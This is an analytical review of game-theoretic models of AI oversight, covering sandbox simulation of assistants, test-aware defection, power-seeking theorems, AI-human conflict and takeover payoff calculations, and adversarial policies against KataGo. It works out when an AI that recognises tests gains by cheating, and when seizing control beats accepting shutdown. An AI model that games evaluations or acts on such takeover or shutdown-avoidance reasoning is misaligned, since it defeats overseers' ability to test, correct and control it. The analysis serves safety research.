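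Without simulation, Alice refuses to deal with the AI assistant Bobble in every equilibrium, because Bobble would defect if she trusted it. If she can pay $7,000 to run a copy of Bobble in a sandbox and learn what it will do, there is a new equilibrium. Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6, trusting it only if the copy cooperates. Otherwise, she trusts it without simulating.

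Each player's probabilities leave the other indifferent between two options. If Bobble, the assistant, defects with probability d, simulating saves Alice an average of $100,000 × d compared with trusting blindly. This equals the $7,000 cost of simulating when d is 7%. Bobble always earns $25,000 by cooperating, while defecting earns $150,000 only when Alice trusts blindly, so both choices earn the same on average when she does that one time in six. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

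Making simulation cheaper makes the assistant more honest. At a cost of $1,000, it defects 1% of the time. Alice does not simulate more often, because her probabilities depend only on the assistant's payoffs. The old equilibrium, in which Alice walks out without simulating, still exists at any positive cost. At $7,000, this equilibrium requires the assistant to defect at least 72% of the time, so that simulating is not worth the money.

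Kovařík and colleagues generalise the result to any game in which the only obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust in the simulated player, subject to a technical condition on ties. If simulation takes few enough resources, such a game has an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation.

In other games, simulation can hurt one or both players. In a zero-sum game, it can benefit only the player who runs it. For instance, the overseer in the T-round escape game could win every time by learning in which round the AI would prepare. In another example, both players end up worse off. Two people could start a profitable business, after which one of them would protect her share with a password. If her partner can simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money, so she refuses to start the business.

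All of this assumes that the copy reveals the AI's exact move, including the result of any randomisation. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers players whose random choices a simulation cannot predict, so the simulation shows only the probability of each move. In the escape game, the overseer would then learn that the AI picks each round with equal probability, and she would still win only one time in T + 1.

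Alice does no better. She is willing to trust an assistant that defects up to 20% of the time, the rate at which her average gain is zero. Whenever she simulates, Bobble therefore does best with an assistant that defects at that rate. Because simulating also lowers her payoff, she would lose overall, so she stops simulating and the cooperative equilibrium disappears. The paper derives another equilibrium for games in which the simulator can also choose a lower level of trust, where she sometimes simulates and sometimes extends the lower level of trust without checking.

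### If the AI can tell a test from the real thing

Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the assistant either does not learn that Alice has simulated it or cannot react to learning this. They expect this assumption to become harder to satisfy as situations grow more complicated and AI systems more capable.

In the trust game, suppose the assistant recognises a simulation with probability q and behaves well whenever it does. Even if Alice simulates every time, an assistant that otherwise defects passes her test with probability q and earns Bobble $150,000 × q on average. Cooperating earns $25,000. If q is above 1/6, defecting is more profitable however often she simulates. Alice expects this, so she walks out. The test is therefore useless to her even if the assistant recognises only one simulation in five, and making simulation cheaper does not help.

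Repeating the test may help. If the assistant had an independent 50% chance of recognising each run as a test, it would recognise all three runs only one time in eight, which is below the threshold. But the clues that reveal the sandbox, such as an implausible date or an empty inbox, are likely to be the same in every run.

Uncertainty about being in a test can also support cooperation between two AI agents. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, first let two agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it. Agents that have watched a simulation know they are not simulated, so they still defect.

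The remedy is to give the simulated agents a simulator too, as well as the agents they simulate, and so on. To stop this from going on forever, the simulator refuses each request with a small probability, such as 1%. Any agent, however many nested simulations it has watched, then has only a 1% chance of being real. All the agents care only about the payoffs in the real game. Suppose each cooperates unless it has seen someone defect. With Turocy and von Stengel's payoffs, an agent that defects gets 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, its defection causes the real agents to defect and get 1 each. Defecting therefore gives an average of 1.02, compared with 2 for cooperating.

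Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setting is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with later rounds counting for less. It therefore has the same drawbacks as repeated games. Agents can use the same threats to enforce unfair arrangements, such as one in which an agent must let the other exploit it whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

Developers who test an AI before release are in a position more like Alice's, since they want to know what the system will do when the consequences are real. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations can remain informative about this only if they allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. They also recommend using game theory to check safety cases (structured arguments that a system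 is safe) that rely on test results. The calculation with q is a small example, showing that developers would have to estimate how often the system recognises tests, and how low that rate must be for a given temptation to cheat.

### Common knowledge of the game

Nearly all these models assume that the players have common knowledge of the game, including the payoffs and who observes what. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* makes this assumption explicitly. Its players are uncertain about the version and the code, but they agree on how likely each combination is and on what each player can see.

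Game theorists can represent uncertainty about the rules by adding a chance move at the start that selects the rules, and letting each player observe part of the result. But they still have to assume common knowledge, now of the chance move's probabilities instead of the rules themselves.

A mistake about what the other side knows can lower the payoff even when both sides agree about everything else. In the game with three versions, suppose she still sees only the first digit, but the assistant believes she sees the full number. The assistant then runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, and she refuses on both of the older versions. The average payoff is 5/6, less than the 1 they would get if the assistant always asked.

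This kind of mistake does more damage in the trust game. Suppose Alice thinks that the assistant never recognises a simulation, when in fact it does so half the time. She simulates with probability 5/6, as before, and Bobble, who knows the true rate, sets the assistant to defect whenever it thinks the situation is real. Alice then trusts the assistant 7 times in 12 and loses about $64,000 on average, including the cost of the simulations. If she had been unable to simulate it, she would have walked out and lost nothing.

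## Conflict models of an AI with its own goal

In the trust game, the assistant is dangerous because the modeller included a $150,000 temptation in its payoffs. Models of open conflict between AI systems and humanity need a more general starting point, because nobody knows what goal a future system might pursue. They usually assume that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to gain power and avoid shutdown, so the details of the goal hardly matter. Omohundro argued for this informally with his chess robot example. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises the idea in theorems.

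### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems concern finite Markov decision processes in which a reward function gives each state a number. The power of a state s is how well an agent could do from there in future, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best strategy starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

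*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) restates the two main theorems in simplified form. In the first, a state that offers every option another state offers, apart from a relabelling of states, has at least as much power as the other state for most reward functions. The second concerns an agent choosing between two regions that it can reach only through that choice. If the larger region contains a relabelled copy of the smaller, entering the larger one is at least as likely to be optimal as entering the smaller, for most reward functions.

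A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for any set of rewards, at least as many permutations support the claim as support its reverse. Each permutation is one way of assigning those rewards to the states.

Suppose an agent must choose permanently between being off, sorting files and playing chess. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 can be assigned, one to each state, in six ways. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other four. If it had 99 things to do instead of two, being off would be best in only one assignment in a hundred.

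An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power ¾ and another to a state with power ⅔, but the first action is optimal with probability only ⅓. This can happen because an action can be a good second choice for many goals but the best choice for few.

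### From keeping options open to disempowering people

These theorems do not involve other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that many kinds of AI would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too.

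The technical meaning of power does not close this gap, because an agent that wants to save whales gains power, in the theorems' sense, whenever it gets into a better position to save them. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad then objects that the same counting argument can also predict harmless behaviour. In his example, the off state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has three states in the small illustration, for white, black and grey sheep, the agent can end up in any of five states, and in three-fifths of the deals the best of them is in Dreamland. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go there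 and stay.

If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. But a sensible agent might regard all sheep as much the same, in which case the prediction is wrong and counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The original result about shutdown has the same weakness, because it depends on the modeller's decision to represent shutdown as one state and everything else as many.

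The more basic objection is that training does not assign rewards at random. If someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, their upbringing made those values far more likely than the reverse. Thorstad expects training on reasonable data to do the same for a capable system.

This is a good reason not to read the theorems as forecasts, but it does not show that training will produce acceptable values. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer, refused to give people tumours to speed up its research. What a chatbot writes about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it could act. Experiments are also needed to find out whether trained systems have stable goals at all. The theorems still show that if the reward leaves out shutdown, the designer has no grounds for expecting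 the system to accept it.

### A prisoner's dilemma over control

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein assume that an AI is misaligned and ask what it and humanity would do to each other. They consider AI systems of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but run a real risk if they try. People can switch off a weaker system, while a much stronger one may need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them.

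Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goal, including shutdown and retraining, and an AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing theirs. Because a limited attack invites retaliation, Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker would try to disempower the other side permanently. The table gives the AI's payoff first:

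| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

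These payoffs rest partly on the law treating an AI system as the property of the company that made it. The company gains by replacing a system that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%. Once replaced, the old system can no longer pursue its own goal, and it can expect the state to side with the company. Threatening to punish it for resisting would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

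Salib and Goldstein write that only the relationship between the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. But that relationship is an assumption, and they acknowledge that other modellers might choose a game of assurance or of chicken. The next table shows that a small change in the payoffs produces either game. The numbers for those two games are illustrative. In all three games, peace is worth 3,000 to each side, and a side that is attacked without fighting back gets 0.

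| Game | Payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent | Payoff when both attack | Best reply to peace | Best reply to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5,000 | 1,000 | Attack | Attack |
| Assurance | 2,500 | 1,000 | Ignore | Attack |
| Chicken | 5,000 | −1,000 | Attack | Ignore |

In the assurance game, peace is an equilibrium, and only the fear of an attack can break it. In chicken, a side that convinces the other it will attack makes the other back down. An AI that expected a war to destroy the data centres it runs on might well be playing one of these games. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a good test for a remedy, but their choice is not evidence that humans and AI systems will face one.

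### Legal rights and repeated trade

One possible remedy is to replace the choice between attack and peace with a milder one, through a law that forbids companies to delete an AI but lets them make it work for them nearly all the time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys under these conditions gets a payoff of 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and the humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so neither side has a reason to change.

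This equilibrium is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division of 3,999 would give the AI more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. The humans might also repeal the law later, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack while it can.

Salib and Goldstein favor giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to fight would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it, but courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goal. The AI would need property rights so that its owner couldn't confiscate the computing time, and the right to sue so that people couldn't force terms on it by threatening to destroy it.

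In this model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading until one of them attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a one-sided attack, so peace seems to be in both sides' interest.

The result requires far more patience than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They say that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But with a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the series is worth 3,000, so no number of trades is enough. They call their numbers schematic, though, and if each trade were worth 300, a discount factor above 0.94 would be enough. Whether contracts prevent conflict depends on how the gains from trade compare with the gains from a takeover, and nobody has measured either.

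Contracts also don't remove the bad equilibrium. If one side attacks, the other gets 0 if it keeps trading and 1,000 if it attacks too, so both will attack if each expects the other to. Contracts can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which is an improvement, but each side still has to trust the other not to attack.

The players must also not know when trade will end. If both could foresee the final round, each would do better to attack in that round than to make one last trade worth 3. Expecting this, each would want to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour lost all its value, an AI would eventually have no reason to keep trading.

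Salib and Goldstein's evidence that trade promotes peace comes from human societies. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found that about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. This evidence may not apply to AIs because, by Salib and Goldstein's own account, even a fairly unintelligent AI would have advantages that people lack, such as being able to copy itself and work 24 hours a day.

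### When neither side is a single player

The model treats all of humanity as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein defend this for the AI systems because millions of copies with identical goals might act as one if they could coordinate. It is harder to defend for humans, because a company that shuts down a misaligned system keeps the benefits while everyone bears the risk of retaliation. The company may therefore attack even when doing so leaves humanity as a whole worse off.

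In the preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) adds that rival groups of people might compete for an AI's loyalty, for example by offering it rewards. Saklakov also conjectures that if even one of several AI systems had nothing to lose by seizing power, the only equilibrium would involve conflict. This is unproven, and rival systems might instead keep one another in check.

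### When a takeover pays

Saklakov's main model has one AI and one group of humans. The AI earns a reward of 1 for every step it runs. While humans remain in control, they shut it down with probability p per step, after which it earns nothing. The AI can instead take over, which costs it C and that step's reward but removes the risk of shutdown forever. The two options are worth:

Staying under human control: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

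Taking over: γ/(1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 0.01, staying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9801) = 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − C. A takeover therefore pays if it costs less than 48.75. Other values give very different answers:

| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per step | Value of staying | Value of a free takeover | A takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
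| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 9.17 | 9 | Never pays |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1 | Never pays |

A free takeover is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above 1/(1 + √p), where p is the risk of shutdown. For a 1% risk, this threshold is about 0.91. Less patient agents stay under human control because taking over would immediately lose them one step's reward. If the AI could keep receiving reward during the takeover, any risk of shutdown would make a free takeover worthwhile, however impatient the AI was.

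Saklakov also claims that almost every reward function gives the AI an incentive to take over. Two footnotes credit this result, one to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and the other to Turner and colleagues, but neither work supports it. The off-switch game gives conditions under which a robot defers to a human. The power-seeking theorems show that at least as many permutations of a reward function favour keeping options open as oppose it, which is much weaker than "almost every". In the illustration with three permanent states, a third of the permutations favour being off. The claim also conflicts with Saklakov's own formula. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a risk of 0.01, the AI has no incentive to take over even at zero cost, however large the reward per step.

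The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability q, and the AI gets nothing when it fails, then with a discount factor of 0.99 and a risk of 0.01, an attempt has an expected payoff of 99q. Staying under human control has an expected payoff of 50.25, so the AI does better by attempting a takeover only if q is above about 0.51. If an attempt lowers the payoff by 10 whether or not it succeeds, the threshold rises to about 0.61. An AI with an even chance of winning would therefore do better to stay under human control.

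The required chance of success falls quickly as shutdown becomes more likely. At a shutdown risk of 0.1% per step, the AI needs a 92% chance, but at a risk of 10%, it needs only 9%. This is Shulman's point that the likelihood of aggression depends on what the AI can expect if it cooperates. If overseers become quicker to shut a system down without also making a takeover harder, they give even a weak AI a reason to attempt one.

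### Whether humans have to strike first

Saklakov then turns the humans into a player. They can trust the AI or strike first, and the AI can cooperate or fight. Most of the payoffs are given only in words:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | High for both | Very low for humans, value of a takeover for the AI |
| Humans strike first | Moderate for humans, 0 for the AI | Low for both |

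According to Saklakov's theorem, if taking over is worth at least as much to the AI as staying, there is no stable peaceful equilibrium and conflict follows. This is correct when the AI strictly gains from a takeover. It will then fight humans who trust it, so trust and cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. But if the two options are worth exactly the same, neither side gains by abandoning peace, so peace is still an equilibrium, although a precarious one.

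The step from the AI's incentive to the humans' response is less secure. Saklakov calls striking first the humans' dominant strategy, but if the AI cooperates, they do better by trusting it. They should strike only if a fight is likely enough. Once they strike, the AI should fight only if its payoff from fighting is at least 0, its payoff from letting them switch it off. Saklakov doesn't say whether the "low" payoff from open conflict is above or below 0.

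In a constructed example, the AI gets 50 from peace, 98 from a takeover and −12 from open conflict. The humans get 10 from peace, 1 from striking an AI that cooperates, −10 from open conflict and −100 from a takeover. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise. The humans strike first 80% of the time, and the AI fights one time in eleven. By far the most common outcome, at 73%, is that the humans shut down an AI that would have cooperated. Open conflict happens only 7% of the time.

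The theorem also assumes that the shutdown risk stays the same when the humans change their strategy. But humans who trusted the AI completely would never shut it down, so the risk would be zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying would then be worth 100, compared with 99 for a free takeover, and the AI would cooperate. So trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium even for an AI that would take over if the shutdown risk were 1%.

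The humans would have to make their trust last, but a company's current managers can't bind their successors, and a legislature that bans the deletion of AI systems can't stop a later one from lifting the ban. An AI that expects the policy to change again faces a risk of shutdown, so the earlier calculation applies.

### An AI that lives off human output

In Saklakov's model, the AI keeps earning its full reward after a takeover without human help. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers an AI that is stronger but more dependent on humans. It gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc and produce more of it.

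If humans can punish theft, and doing so costs them less than putting up with it, the AI buys its zinc. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong for anyone to punish and that people have nowhere else to go. It could seize everything at once, but people would then produce less in future. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything now, s what it gets in each later period if it does so, and T what it could collect every period as a tax that leaves people willing to work. Taxing is at least as good as seizing if

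T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With illustrative values of S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI prefers to tax if its discount factor is at least ⅔.

An AI that cares enough about the future therefore takes over in Saklakov's model, because shutdown would deprive it of that future, but holds back in Thompson's, because ruined people produce little. Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that care only about the short term, and Thompson warns that this could backfire. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would stay under human control in most of Saklakov's cases but would seize everything in the zinc example.

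These conclusions differ because the models make different assumptions about how much the AI earns without willing human workers. If machines could replace those workers, so that s rose from 10 to 40, the AI would hold back only with a discount factor of 1 or more, which the model rules out. Saklakov's model can be changed in the opposite direction by letting the AI's income after a takeover fall to a fraction k of what it was. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a risk of 0.01, a free takeover is then worth 99k, which beats staying only if k is above about 0.51, so an AI that would lose half its income without human cooperation would leave the humans in charge.

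The AI that taxes people in Thompson's model already controls them, which makes the result less reassuring. Thompson compares the AI to a rational autocrat and accepts that the same logic could lead it to enslave people while keeping them healthy enough to work. An AI could take over for Saklakov's reasons and then show restraint for Thompson's, in which case humanity would survive but lose control.

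People have more bargaining power in two of Thompson's other cases. If several equally strong AI systems each control a territory, people can move to a territory where the AI takes less. The same inequality then applies, with s as the income left after they have gone. This protection disappears if the AI systems collude. In the other case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, and people refuse to produce more than they need to live on. A patient enough AI then pays in advance for the zinc it wants. Thompson adapts this idea from research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. But the model only allows the AI to trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, and a system that no government can restrain could presumably also force them to work.

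Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue that an advanced AI may still need people, as do Salib and Goldstein. Even if the AI were better than people at everything, it could gain by leaving zinc production to them and spending its time on something more valuable, such as engineering. This shows that human labour would be worth something to the AI, but not that it would be worth more than the land, food and energy that keep people alive. If the AI could use those resources to run machines that produced more zinc, it would gain by replacing the people.

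Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly. Such a system would have little reason to steal, but its activities might still harm people, as pollution does. Thompson suggests that people could pay the AI to limit the damage, but it is unclear what they could offer a system that needs nothing from them.

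## Experiments in games with exact rules

The models of conflict assume that players find their best strategy. Saklakov's AI, for instance, takes over exactly when a takeover would benefit it according to the formula. A learned system only approximates its best strategy. Board games are good for measuring how closely, because the rules and results are unambiguous and, in some small games, a computer can work out the correct move in every position.

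### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and score points for territory. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

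Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. Each opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It began with random play and trained against frozen copies of KataGo, using KataGo's network to predict the replies. Because it would have learned little from losing every game, it first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

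The first attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack against this patched version, and the new attacker found a deeper flaw. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for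 most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture.

The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. People can also use its strategy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose to anyone.

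### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's training included a small share of games that started from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program. Using a slightly different ring, the retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks, which had been trained more on such positions, and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which the defender learned to beat the latest attacker, and a new attacker then learned to beat the defender. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. A transformer can relate distant points directly, and KataGo's developer had suggested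 that the older design might be unable to follow a large ring.

| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
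| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences increased the computing power needed for attacks, and extra search often helped the defenders. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary of the project, reports that another ring attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. Still, the last attacker in the arms race had used only 26% as much computing power as the defender, and the separately trained one less than 5%. Defenders needed little computing power to learn to beat any fixed attacker, but what they learned did not carry over to the next variation of the attack, even when a human would hardly have noticed the difference.

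In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains why the flaw is so persistent. Ring fights vary in the size of the ring, the spaces inside it, the state of the groups around it and much else, so there are an enormous number of distinct cases. These rarely come up when the program plays itself, and what it learns from ordinary fights does not seem to transfer to them. Each attacker finds one or two of the gaps and doesn't need more.

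The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that it has since released transformer networks too. The attacks in the table date from 2024, so they don't show whether the newer networks have the same weakness. Greater strength is no reason to assume that they don't, and neither is a transformer design, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost.

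### Why superhuman play can be far from a winning strategy

A high win rate doesn't prove that a player has a winning strategy, because a winning strategy must beat every opponent and a win rate is an average over the opponents the player has met. Under the usual computer rules, Go has no draws and every game ends, so one side must have a winning strategy from the start. A program that loses 97% of its games to a player whom amateurs can beat hasn't found that strategy. Wang and colleagues note that an idealised form of self-play would converge to an equilibrium that no opponent could exploit. But real training covers only the positions that come up, and an opponent who plays strangely can lead the game to positions the program hasn't trained on.

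Nobody can compute the correct move for every position in Go, so Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used two smaller games that a computer can solve exactly. They trained programs with the method of AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi from self-play, and compared each of the programs' moves with the solver's.

In Connect Four, the program chose a best move 78.5% of the time, but it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games. The first mistake usually came within the first few moves. The solver ranks a quick win above a slow one, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a victory. But in a game that Kong and colleagues followed move by move, the position changed repeatedly between won, drawn and lost.

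Their other game, Chomp, starts with a rectangle of squares. A player picks a square and removes it together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The first player has a winning strategy on any board with more than one square. Chomp has no draws, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. If the first player opened by taking only the bottom-right square, the second player would have a winning reply. But every opening move removes the bottom-right square, so the first player could have opened with that reply and reached the same winning position, which contradicts the assumption.

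The proof does not identify the strategy. On a square board, the strategy is simple. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copies the opponent's moves from one to the other. In the games that Kong and colleagues traced on square boards, the program made the correct move whenever there was one. On 9-by-10 and 10-by-11 boards, where no such simple strategy is available, its first move was wrong in all 60 games on each board.

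They then added the solver's answers to the training. The program now played all 60 games on the larger board without a mistake, but only 34 of 60 on the smaller one and still none in Connect Four. Even on the larger board, it chose correctly in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. Some of those positions may never arise against a player who opens correctly, so these errors do not prove that an opponent could beat the program.

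These are two small games, and longer training might have closed more of the gap. An older comparison with a different kind of program had a similar result. According to *Analysing KataGo* (2024), the two best programs for the board game Awari were thought to play almost perfectly until researchers solved the game and found that the programs chose a correct move 82% and 87% of the time. Even a player that is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets through 40 moves without a mistake only 45% of the time.

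The same caution applies to any safeguard that is itself a learned player, such as the filters that Nakamura and colleagues trained. The attackers in Go did have the advantage of unlimited practice against a copy that never changed. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while somebody is probing them, which would remove that advantage. People also may not find a stronger system's blind spot in time. Go players had studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their attacker did.

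### What a chess rating predicts

Chess organisations summarise a player's strength as an Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a small-town player gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master rated 2,400. A neighbour looks up what that would require, and the answer is a rating of 2,330, which he is nowhere near.

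The expected score does not separate wins from draws. A score of 0.91 over a hundred games could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Draws are common between the best programs. Stockfish's developers report that version 18 of the chess engine, one of the strongest, gains up to 46 points over version 17. That gain corresponds to an expected score of only about 0.57, but version 18 wins four times as many pairs of games as it loses because many pairs are tied.

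Ratings also rank all players on a single scale. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula implies that A beats C even more often. The neighbour in Yudkowsky's story says that this did not have to be true of chess, but mostly is. This pattern fails for the ring attacker. A score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 points above it, and the amateurs who beat the attacker would have to be rated higher still. According to KataGo's rating page, the project uses a variety of networks to avoid such circles, and the ratings may be somewhat inflated because the networks play only one another.

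A rating applies only to the game in which the player earned it. A chess rating does not predict the result when one side starts without a rook, and it predicts even less about a struggle for control of a company or a country.

### Handicap matches

Handicap games measure how large a head start makes up for a difference in skill. In 2007, the chess program Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each one a pawn down, and won the match 5½–2½. Engines have improved a great deal since, and Stockfish's developers now describe it as stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware.

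The most recent test was in Go in July 2026, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Computer analysis valued this head start at about 18.5 points and gave him a 99% chance of winning before the third game began. That figure cannot be a human player's actual chance of winning. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026), his estimated chance also passed 99% in the first game, which he lost after one serious error. He won the other two games by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

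Shin had said beforehand that nobody can currently beat an AI in an even game, and he did not think the result showed that he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones. Three games is also a small sample. But some analysts had thought that as many as six stones might be necessary, so some people who know the game well badly misjudged how large a head start would offset the program's skill. Guesses about the head start needed in war or politics deserve less confidence, because no such contest has taken place.

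Shin also remarked that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. This makes sense because KataGo normally predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, so from a losing position it predicts a nearly perfect answer to every trap. A program with a model of Shin, as the ring attacker had a model of KataGo, might have steered towards positions that people find difficult and needed less help to win. The match is therefore weak evidence about how an AI with a model of its human opponents would perform.

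### Does skill decide contests outside board games?

Yudkowsky has long argued that one can predict that a much better chess player will win even if one cannot predict any of the moves. He expects the same of a contest between humanity and a far more capable AI. Others doubt that the world is enough like chess for the comparison to hold.

Erik Hoel argues in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that intelligence looks decisive only when everything else is equal. He expects that even a casual chess player like him would beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns. In the strategy game StarCraft, he thinks great human players would win consistently if the AI started 30 seconds late. He compares a lone AI facing all of humanity to a StarCraft player with one worker against a map full of enemy bases.

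Hoel's examples are thought experiments, but he is right that no amount of skill helps against an opponent who has a winning strategy and plays it. In practice the stronger side needs only an opponent who makes mistakes, as Rybka did. Hoel's conclusion also depends on his starting position. One reader replied that people are more likely to voluntarily hand their decisions to AI systems, in which case an AI with its own goals would not start with one worker.

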